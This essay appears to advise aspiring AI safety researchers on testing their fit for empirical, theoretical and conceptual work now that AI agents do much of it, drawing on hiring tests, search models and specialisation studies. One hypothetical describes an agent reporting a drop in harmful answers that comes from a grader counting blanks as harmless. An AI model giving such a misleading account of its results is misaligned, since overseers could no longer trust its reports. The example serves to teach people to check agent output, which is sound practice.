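Nanda encouraged AI use in his 12-hour admission task to see how well applicants would do research with the tools they would really use. They were still responsible for the quality of the result, and he warned that he would reject write-ups that read like careless AI output. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* page, by contrast, says the programme monitors applications for AI writing and may disqualify people who use it without permission.

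Both rules make sense, because an essay about an applicant's own ideas should come from the applicant, while a research project done without AI would poorly reflect the job. The weakness of Nanda's rule is that agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, can do more and more of a 12-hour project. A good result therefore becomes weaker evidence of fit unless the grader knows what an agent would have produced alone.

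Testing people without AI doesn't solve this problem, because working well alone and working well with AI are different abilities. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) analysed how 667 people solved problems with and without an AI model. People who were better at understanding others' perspectives did better with AI, but not alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which restates the statistics, adds that people using AI improved even on questions that neither they nor the AI could solve alone.

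The models in the experiment, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, are now old, and answering set problems is very different from research. Still, the result shows why an unaided test can be a poor guide to assisted work. Suppose a test taken without AI correlates 0.33 with how well someone does research without AI, and that this correlates 0.6 with how well they do research with AI. If nothing else connects the test with assisted research, it correlates only about 0.20 with performance in the job as it now exists.

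Employers' views of the job have changed too. At the end of 2025, MATS conducted 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had completely changed in three years, and teams were moving towards agents that build whole features by themselves. Senior engineers used these tools far better than junior ones. They noticed the AI's bad designs and told it what to fix, while juniors often accepted its code and built something that others later had to rewrite.

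The interviewees concluded that automation was raising the standard for people. They expected that within two to five years, demand would fall for junior staff who mainly carry out technical work and rise for people with research taste who can check AI output. But when interviewed, they still strongly preferred people who could run experiments quickly on an existing agenda. According to MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page, Conmy also puts fast execution first, and he values a good sense of what to do next. Fast execution probably now depends more on how quickly someone can direct and check an AI agent.

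These are impressions from a small number of interviews, and they are already a year old. They are better evidence of what employers say they want than of what makes a researcher good. When a reader asked how well the predictions in the previous report, from 2024, had held up, the author replied that MATS hadn't formally checked.

### Anthropic's disappearing test

In Anthropic's take-home test for performance engineers, candidates speed up code for a simulated chip. The test has always allowed AI because its designer, Hume, wanted it to resemble the job, where people also use AI. By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then had to keep redesigning the test as stronger models arrived.

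| Version | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | Four hours to debug a program and make it faster | Claude Opus 4 beat almost all candidates |
| Second | Two hours, starting where Opus 4 had struggled, with less debugging and more need for clever ideas | Claude Opus 4.5 passed in under an hour and matched the best human score within two |
| Abandoned attempt | A hard problem from Anthropic's own work, about rearranging data on a chip | Opus 4.5 solved it when given longer to think |
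| Third | Unusual puzzles with a tiny set of allowed instructions | Opus 4.5 did worse than Hume's colleagues |

Before the abandoned attempt, Hume had considered banning AI, but thought a ban would be hard to enforce and wanted candidates to distinguish themselves with the tools they would have at work. Another suggestion was to require candidates to do much better than Claude alone. But candidates spent about half of the two hours understanding the problem, and by then Claude would be far ahead, so their best strategy might be to watch it work.

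The third version of the test sacrificed realism to stay hard for the model. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work, which suggests that the test still measured ability. But candidates learn little about whether they would enjoy the job from solving puzzles with strange instructions. Hume says Anthropic's engineers now do more difficult debugging, system design and checking that systems work correctly, all of which are hard to test in a short time.

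Anthropic also released the original problem for anyone to try. The score is the number of steps the simulated chip takes, so lower is better. The best human score in two hours was about 1,790, and Opus 4.5 reached 1,363 after many hours in an improved setup. When Hume published the account in January 2026, the fastest human solution with unlimited time was still well ahead of Claude's best. Anthropic has released stronger models since then, so humans may have lost that lead, and the third version may no longer be hard for Claude. The problem is still a good test of whether someone enjoys this kind of engineering, provided they work without AI for at least the first few hours.

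### What is left to test in each kind of work

In empirical work, agents can write and run the code, so the person mostly contributes by choosing the question, noticing when a result is wrong and deciding what to do next. If coding by hand is becoming a smaller part of the job, that may be another reason, besides selection, why the conventional coding test at MATS didn't predict mentors' ratings. By 2026, according to *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, applicants were taking a coding test that focused on evaluating language models' outputs and came with an AI assistant. The applicant found the assistant frustratingly stupid and got what seemed to be a low score.

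A quick way to test the same skill is to have the person check an agent's finished project. Suppose extra training makes a model return a blank for 40 of 100 questions, and the grading program counts every blank as harmless. The agent then reports that the training cut harmful answers from 30 in 100 to 4. Someone who reads ten randomly chosen answers has a better than 99% chance of seeing a blank. Accepting the 4% without reading any answers skips the most basic check. A friend can plant faults like this in some projects and leave others alone, then count the faults the person finds and their false alarms.

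In theoretical research, AI systems have now solved major open problems, so being able to prove a textbook theorem unaided is weaker evidence of what someone could add. The skill is still worth testing, because a person who can't follow a proof will struggle to direct an AI that writes them. But more of the person's contribution now comes from deciding what to prove and judging whether the result means what they hoped.

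In AI debate, for example, a person might want to show that Bob can expose Alice's lies, and ask an AI to prove that "for every lie, there is a strategy for Bob that exposes it". Suppose each lie cites at least one bad paper. The AI can prove the statement in a line, because if paper 17 is bad, the strategy "always challenge paper 17" works. This is useless to Bob, who doesn't know which paper is bad. The person needed to prove the much stronger claim that a single strategy exposes every lie. A good test is to give someone an informal claim, let them use AI to formalise and prove it, and see whether they notice that they have proved the wrong thing.

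These changes also affect enjoyment. Someone who loves finding proofs may be bored by stating problems and checking an AI's answers, while someone who found proofs tedious may like theory more than they expected. A theory test should include both kinds of work, and the person should note how they felt about each.

Conceptual work may be the hardest to judge from a finished product, since AI can write a fluent essay for almost any position and no experiment or proof will expose a weak one. Live discussion helps. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an interview for the OpenAI stream at MATS. The applicant received a paper the day before, and the 25-minute interview consisted of a short presentation and a discussion of research interests. The applicant was unprepared when the interviewer brought up one of the application essays, so stumbling over one's own essay doesn't prove that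 AI wrote it.

A person can try something similar by writing a page with AI help, waiting two days, and defending it to a friend without notes. Suppose the page argues that monitoring can protect people from AI systems that nobody can explain, and the friend asks what happens if the monitored system is much more capable than the monitor. Someone who understands the argument can say which step this threatens and how they would change the conclusion. If they can only repeat the page, it is weak evidence of their own ability.

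AI can also serve as an extra judge. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* describes how a funder read more than 100 applications for research on corrigibility, which means designing AI systems to accept correction or shutdown. The funder noted whether each application seemed promising before giving it to a separate copy of Claude. Someone practising conceptual work can do the same with three essays, writing down their own view of each before asking the AI for its objections. Any serious objection they missed would be useful to know about, though agreeing with the AI wouldn't show that they are right.

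### One project, done twice

The most direct way to separate a person's contribution from the tool's is to do the same small project twice, once partly without AI and once with full AI help, with eight hours for each run. The person could first test whether a small language model abandons correct answers when a user disagrees. To avoid repeating the work, they could then test whether the model does so when the user claims to be an expert.

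In the first run, an agent may write code from the person's instructions, because researchers now rarely need to do that by hand. But the person works without AI when designing the comparison, predicting the result, reading the model's answers, choosing the next experiment and explaining the findings. In the second run, they use AI however they like. The run with limited AI use should come first, because otherwise the AI's ideas would carry over to it.

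The person also needs to know what the AI could do without them. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, found that the best predictor of whether AI helped was whether the person or the AI did better alone. People with AI did much better than people alone when the AI was the stronger of the two, but not when the person was. A large improvement in the second run may therefore show only that the AI is good at the task. The person can check this by having an agent answer the second question alone, which takes a few minutes of their time.

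A researcher then marks all three results out of ten without knowing which is which. Submitting short lists of claims, evidence and next steps helps, because the prose might reveal where AI was used.

| Partly without AI | With full AI help | AI alone | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 5 | The person has good judgement and uses AI to get further |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | The AI did most of the work |
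| 3 | 7 | 4 | The person works well with AI but not alone |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | The person gave up good ideas of their own for the AI's worse ones |

If someone scores 3 alone and 7 with AI, and the AI scores 7 by itself, they shouldn't treat the assisted score as evidence of fit. They also shouldn't conclude that they are a poor fit, because a beginner's 3 may improve quickly with practice. If the AI scores only 4 by itself, they have more reason for optimism, since Riedl and Weidmann's results suggest that working well with AI is a separate ability. They should still check that they can catch the AI's mistakes. Someone who scores 7 alone but 5 with AI, when the AI also scores 5 by itself, has probably found a bad habit that they can fix by writing down their own plan before asking for the AI's.

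The marks are noisy, and practice gives the second run a small advantage. If a grader's marks for equally good work typically vary by about one point, the gap between two marks typically varies by about 1.4. A gap of one point is therefore almost no evidence of a real difference, while a gap of three or more would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Even a gap that large could arise because one question was harder than the other, so a second pair of projects is worth doing before drawing a strong conclusion.

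### More tests in a month

AI also makes tests faster. Someone who once needed a month to build and run a single experiment may now be able to spend a week each on empirical work, theory and conceptual work. By the earlier calculation, trying all three instead of one raises the expected gain from 0.13 to 0.28 standard deviations at a validity of 0.33. But if AI does so much of the work that the validity drops to 0.17, the expected gain from three tests is only 0.15. Nearly all the benefit of the extra tests disappears unless the person still does the parts that show their own ability.

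A person can also use the time AI saves to make more decisions within a single direction. If an agent can build and run an experiment overnight that used to take a week to build, the person might choose five follow-ups in a week instead of one. They then have a better chance of seeing whether their choices are improving, which used to be hard to tell from a short project. AI can also find a gap in a proof or raise an objection to an essay within minutes, so a beginner can fix the obvious problems before asking a researcher to read the work.

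A researcher still needs time to read and judge each finished project. A week of quick progress with an agent also can't show how someone would cope with a problem that neither they nor the AI can solve for months.

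## When to stop exploring and specialise

Testing research directions takes time away from working in one, even when AI does much of the work. So a person with several options has to decide what to test first and when to stop. Economists and statisticians have solved simplified versions of both problems.

### Which direction to test first

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagines a row of closed boxes. Each contains an unknown reward and costs something to open. A searcher can open them in any order, stop at any time and keep the best reward found so far. The best strategy is to give each box a "reservation price", which is the guaranteed reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box first. If opening a box takes no time, its reservation price z solves

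c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

where c is the cost of opening the box, x is the unknown reward and E means the average over everything x might be. The searcher opens the box with the highest z, then the next highest, and stops once the best reward found is above the reservation price of every closed box.

Weitzman gives an example in which a company will use at most one of two technologies. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and will save either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, developing only alpha is worth 55.5 and developing only omega is worth 19.7. Yet the company should start with omega, because that plan is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha is worth 55.9. By starting with omega, the company has to pay for alpha only if omega fails.

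The difference in value is tiny, but the reasoning is useful. A box's reservation price depends on how good its good outcomes are and how likely they are. How bad the bad outcomes are doesn't affect it, because the searcher can always take something else.

Suppose someone expects their fit for empirical work to be 0.3 standard deviations above average and their fit for theory to be average. They already know a lot about their coding, so the change in their estimate after a test of empirical work would have a standard deviation of only 0.2, compared with 0.5 for a test of theory. If taking each test is as bad as losing 0.02 standard deviations of fit, the reservation prices are 0.48 for empirical work and 0.68 for theory. They should test theory first, even though they expect to be worse at it.

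In Weitzman's model, a searcher must open a box before taking what is inside, but a researcher can start a job in empirical work without first testing their fit for it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, studies search without Weitzman's requirement and finds that the order of opening boxes and the rule for when to stop can both change. In the example, the theory test still comes first, but the second test is often unnecessary.

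| Estimate of fit for theory after the test | Probability | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.48 | 17% | Choose theory |
| 0.12 to 0.48 | 24% | Test empirical work too |
| Below 0.12 | 59% | Choose empirical work without testing it |

80,000 Hours' *Career exploration* suggests a simpler version of the same idea, which is to rank paths by how much good the person would do in the best tenth of scenarios, try the top one, and move to the next if it isn't going that well. This ranking ignores how much time and money a test takes and how much it would reveal, so it can favour a path that takes years to judge. 80,000 Hours also warns that the strategy works only if the person could cope with failure, which means having savings and a backup plan.

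### When to stay and when to switch

In Weitzman's model, the searcher collects a reward only after the search ends. But researchers produce work while they learn about their fit. The Gittins index covers this situation, and Robert Miller's *Job Matching and Occupational Choice* (1984) applied it to careers.

The index for a direction is the guaranteed yearly output that would leave someone indifferent between accepting it permanently and trying the direction first, with the guarantee still available if they leave. Each year, the person should work in the direction with the highest index, switching when poor results push its index below another's.

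For example, suppose someone has a 20% chance of being excellent at theory and producing 3 units of output a year, and an 80% chance of producing only 0.5. The average is 1, and a year of work will show which it is. After each year, there is a 10% chance that the work stops mattering or the person has to leave the field. The index λ then solves

λ = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 3 + 0.8λ)

which gives about 2.3. The person should therefore try theory even if they could certainly produce 2 units a year in empirical work, twice what they expect from theory. After a bad year, the index for theory drops to 0.5 and they should leave.

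The index gives the best possible strategy only if working in one direction reveals nothing about the others, switching carries no penalty, and there is no fixed end date. Research careers meet none of these conditions. For example, someone who learns that they hate being stuck has learned something about both theory and conceptual work. Switching can also do lasting harm in what 80,000 Hours calls "elevator" careers, such as academia, where people who leave the standard track find it hard to get back on. When two options look about equally good, 80,000 Hours therefore suggests first trying the one that is easier to reverse.

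People may also stay too long because they dislike giving up on something they have invested in. 80,000 Hours cites an experiment by the economist Steven Levitt, in which 22,500 people who couldn't decide whether to make a big change in their lives tossed a coin. On important questions, people who made the change ended up 2.2 points happier on a ten-point scale. The coin toss makes this better evidence of causation than comparing people who chose to quit with people who chose to stay. But the participants were evenly torn, and Levitt measured their happiness rather than how well they worked.

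80,000 Hours' rule of thumb for investigating options before taking a job is to stop when the best guess stops changing or the time budget runs out. It suggests budgeting months for something like medical school and much less time for a decision that is easy to reverse. It also points out that a person can be right to stop while still feeling very uncertain.

The weakness of this rule is that a test can be more likely to change someone's best guess and still be less valuable. Suppose two directions are level after several tests, and another test would shift the estimate for one of them by about 0.05 standard deviations. That test has a 50% chance of changing the person's choice, but is worth only 0.02 standard deviations because the two directions are so close. Suppose instead that an untested direction is half a standard deviation behind the favourite, and a test of it has a validity of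 0.5. This test has only a 16% chance of changing the choice, but is worth twice as much.

A person's guess about which direction suits them best can also stay the same because the tests are bad. Someone who takes three coding courses and still prefers empirical work hasn't learned whether theory would suit them. The rule works better if the person starts counting only after trying every direction that could plausibly be the best fit.

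### How long to test

These rules leave out the *horizon*, the working time left in which a choice of direction can produce results. To see how much it matters, suppose someone has T months left and tests three equally promising directions for m months each, producing nothing during the tests. They then spend the remaining T − 3m months on the direction that looked best.

Longer tests are more accurate, but with diminishing returns. Let r² = m/(m + 8), so that a one-month test has a validity of 0.33 and an eight-month test has 0.71. Suppose also that the person's output varies between directions with a standard deviation of half its mean. The best of three scores averages 0.846 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing by score raises output by 0.5 × 0.846 × r, or 0.423r. Their total output, measured in months of average work, is

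(T − 3m)(1 + 0.423r)

| Horizon | Best length for each test | Share of time spent testing | Gain over picking blindly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2–3 days | 2% | 2% |
| 3 years | 2 weeks | 4% | 6% |
| 5 years | 1 month | 5% | 8% |
| 10 years | 2½ months | 6% | 13% |
| 20 years | 5 months | 6% | 18% |

When many years remain, the time spent testing each direction only needs to be roughly right. Two months on each would be too short with 20 years left, but would still give 98% of the best possible output. With only three years left, spending two months on each would be worse than picking a direction at random and starting immediately.

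80,000 Hours suggests that people focused on impact make exploration a top priority for 5–20% of their career, or 2–8 years. The best share of time in this example is at or below the bottom of that range. 80,000 Hours starts from the "secretary problem", a hiring puzzle whose solution is to spend the first 37% of the search only looking, then take the first candidate better than all the earlier ones. That share is too high for careers because the puzzle ignores the time and effort of looking and rewards only finding the best option. 80,000 Hours is considering a much wider choice than three kinds of research, which is a good reason to explore for longer.

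Assuming that tests produce nothing is pessimistic, since a trial project can lead to a paper. The answer also depends heavily on other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Best test, 3 years left | Best test, 20 years left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 weeks | 5 months |
| Testing produces half as much as average work | 1 month | 7 months |
| Testing produces as much as average work | 3 months | 13 months |
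| Each month of testing raises later monthly output by 0.5% of the average | 3 weeks | 11 months |
| Output doubles over the first three years in a direction | 10 days | 5 months |
| Output varies between directions by only a quarter of its mean | 5 days | 3 months |

Producing publishable work during a test makes the biggest difference, because the only remaining downside is the delay in reaching the better direction. This favours mentored fellowships over courses for anyone who needs a long test. Transferable skills matter mostly over a long horizon, when there is more time to use them. They only count if the person wouldn't have learned them by specialising, such as enough mathematics to notice when an experiment is designed around the wrong question.

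The example fixes all three tests in advance, but a real person can stop after one. They can repeat the calculation before each new test, comparing the months it takes with the extra output it should bring. If two directions are level, a one-month test of one of them is worthwhile when the horizon is longer than about 15 months. If the tested direction is a quarter of a standard deviation behind, the horizon has to be nearly four years, and if it is half a standard deviation behind, about 17 years. Most people with a clear favourite should therefore stop testing, even if they still feel uncertain.

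### Evidence on early and late specialisation

No experiment has assigned researchers to specialise early or late, but the difference between English and Scottish universities comes fairly close to one for students. English students choose a subject before university and study little else. Scottish students usually take several subjects for two years before choosing. *Discovering One's Talent* (Malamud, 2009) uses this difference to test whether trying several fields helps people choose.

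Malamud compared how often English and Scottish graduates take jobs unrelated to their degree. English graduates have more specialised skill to lose by switching, so they should switch less if a degree mainly teaches skills. But they also chose their field with less information, so they should switch more if studying a field mainly shows people whether it suits them. Among 1980 graduates, about 42% of the Scottish group switched, and they were about 6 percentage points less likely to do so than the English group. Choosing with more information seems to have mattered more than gaining extra specialised skill.

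This comparison is good evidence of causation because the two systems differ for historical reasons. Some students cross the border to study, and undecided ones may prefer Scotland, so the main estimate is based on where people lived before university. Wales requires students to choose as early as England does, and its graduates switched at about the same rate as English ones. Switching rates also did not differ significantly between England and Scotland for graduate degrees, where both countries require early choices. The main weakness is that the comparison involves only two countries, whose employers might differ in how much they care about a relevant degree.

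Fewer switches don't necessarily mean better careers. In *Breadth vs. Depth*, Malamud (2010) found that graduates who switched earned about 7% less at first than those who didn't, but the gap had disappeared six years later. Average earnings in the two countries did not differ significantly in the first year or after six. One explanation is that the benefits of a better match and of extra skill roughly cancel out. Another is that early specialisers can correct their mistakes by switching. Either way, the result is reassuring for someone who has to choose soon but can change direction later.

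Comparing people who specialised early with people who specialised late would be misleading, because undecided people probably both choose later and switch more often. *The Major Decision*, another study of specialisation at university, reports that students who specialise later are more likely to work outside their subject. This looks like the opposite of Malamud's result, but the difference between the students would probably explain it. For the same reason, the careers of researchers who explored for a long time are weak evidence of what exploring did for them.

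A study of established scientists seems to support exploring first. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists. It compared how widely people spread their work before and during a hot streak, a period in which someone produces their highest-impact work close together. For scientists, it measured impact by citations over ten years and grouped each person's papers into topics by the references they shared.

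In all three groups, people worked on unusually varied topics or styles before a hot streak and unusually few during it. A streak was 19.2% more likely than usual to begin when scientists went from exploring to focusing. Exploring or focusing alone made a streak less likely than usual. John Fenn, for example, worked on many topics before concentrating on electrospray ionisation, a way of preparing large molecules for analysis that won him a Nobel prize.

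The pattern is consistent across fields and levels of success, but it doesn't show that exploring causes hot streaks. A scientist who stumbles on an excellent idea will naturally drop other topics to pursue it, so the idea could explain both the focus and the streak. Even if exploring helps people find such ideas, these scientists were moving between topics they already knew how to study, which is different from a beginner finding out whether they can prove theorems.

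The finding by Güllich and colleagues that world-class performers had practised more in other disciplines when young has a similar limitation, because nobody assigned them to that practice. Trying several disciplines may have helped them find the right one, but people with unusual talent may simply be able to start late and still reach the top. Most of the data on early practice also come from sport, where spreading the physical strain may be a separate benefit.

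### The cost of moving later

When researchers who have already specialised make a big move, their new work tends to have less impact. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far each new paper or patent was from its authors' earlier work, and found that impact fell steeply with distance. It found this penalty in different fields, at different career stages, and among both more and less productive researchers. Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields* reports that the data covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015, and that the penalty has grown over time.

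Some of the penalty could arise because researchers whose ideas are running out have more reason to try something new, and they might have produced weaker papers anyway. However, the penalty also appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people had a reason to change topic that was unrelated to problems with their earlier work. That makes it more likely that moving itself lowers impact, at least at first. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer praises the data but suggests that the timing of rewards and changes in journals' preferences could explain some of the result. The reviewer also thinks the study gives too little attention to the benefits of moving.

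Research on biomedical scientists supports the same conclusion. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compares periods in the same person's career, which rules out the explanation that specialists are simply better scientists. An increase of one standard deviation in specialisation was associated with 25.7% more impact per paper. The benefit was smaller for people with more experience, but specialising didn't seem harmful at any career stage in the data. As with hot streaks, though, a good idea could lead someone to specialise and also bring them more citations.

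*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that the most productive scientists change topics less than average in the first 12 years of their careers, and more later on. It suggests that some early switchers may have left a topic because it was boring or too hard to make progress in. If so, their poor productivity caused the switching, and staying wouldn't have made them productive.

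This evidence is not a strong argument against cheap tests for beginners, because they have hardly any earlier work to move away from. Someone who tries theory for a month before their first empirical job loses only that month, but someone who does the same ten years later may also give up a reputation and a detailed knowledge of what others have tried. The evidence therefore favours doing the most distant tests first. Someone who is fairly sure about empirical work but curious about theory should try theory now and can choose between two empirical topics later, when moving between them should still be fairly easy.

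### Short timelines and a changing field

Many people in AI safety expect AI systems to take over most research, or to become dangerous, within a few years. This shorter horizon is the argument for committing early. In the example above, someone with three years left should spend two weeks on each direction, not five months. 80,000 Hours says that fast-moving technologies become harder to influence over time, so early work may be worth more. MATS says its Residency exists partly because foundational problems often need years of sustained effort, and a person who expects to have only three years can't spend one of them exploring.

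Short timelines also change which directions to test first. A yearly chance that the work will come too late has the same effect as a higher interest rate. In Weitzman's example, raising the rate from 10% to 12% reverses the order, so the company should develop the quick and reliable technology first. Short timelines therefore count more against a direction that takes a long time to judge, as theory often does, than against one that gives answers in days.

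An uncertain forecast justifies longer tests than a fixed deadline, though people often treat the two as the same. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that their work will stop mattering within three years, and that the risk is the same every year. They then have a 25% chance of having more than six years. Their best test length is about a month for each direction, roughly twice as long as with a fixed three-year deadline. If the 50% point is ten years away, the best length is nearly four months, compared with two and a half for a fixed ten-year deadline. The long shot at theory in the Gittins example also keeps much of its appeal under the three-year forecast, where its index is still 1.9, almost twice its average output.

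Specialised skill loses value when a field changes quickly, which counts against committing early. Malamud argues that later specialisation in education should do better, other things being equal, when the job market is volatile. AI safety seems volatile in this way, since some teams told MATS that their way of working had completely changed in three years. Someone who had spent those years becoming very fast at writing experiment code by hand would have lost much of their advantage to AI agents.

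The reply is right about skill, but it doesn't justify long exploration, because test results go out of date too. Suppose someone has 20 years left, but the advantage of choosing the best-looking direction halves every two years as AI changes what each kind of work requires. The best test length then falls from five months to under three weeks, because a long test would mostly give a precise measure of their fit for work that will soon change.

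Short timelines and rapid change are both reasons to keep tests short, but they lead to different plans afterwards. If the main worry is short timelines, the person should choose a direction and stay with it. If it is rapid change, they should commit for a year or two and then test again, starting with whichever direction has changed most. The second plan takes little extra time even if timelines do turn out to be short, because three weeks on each of three directions is about two months. It also gives them a reason to choose first jobs where they learn skills that will still be useful after the next change, such as how to tell whether a surprising result is real.
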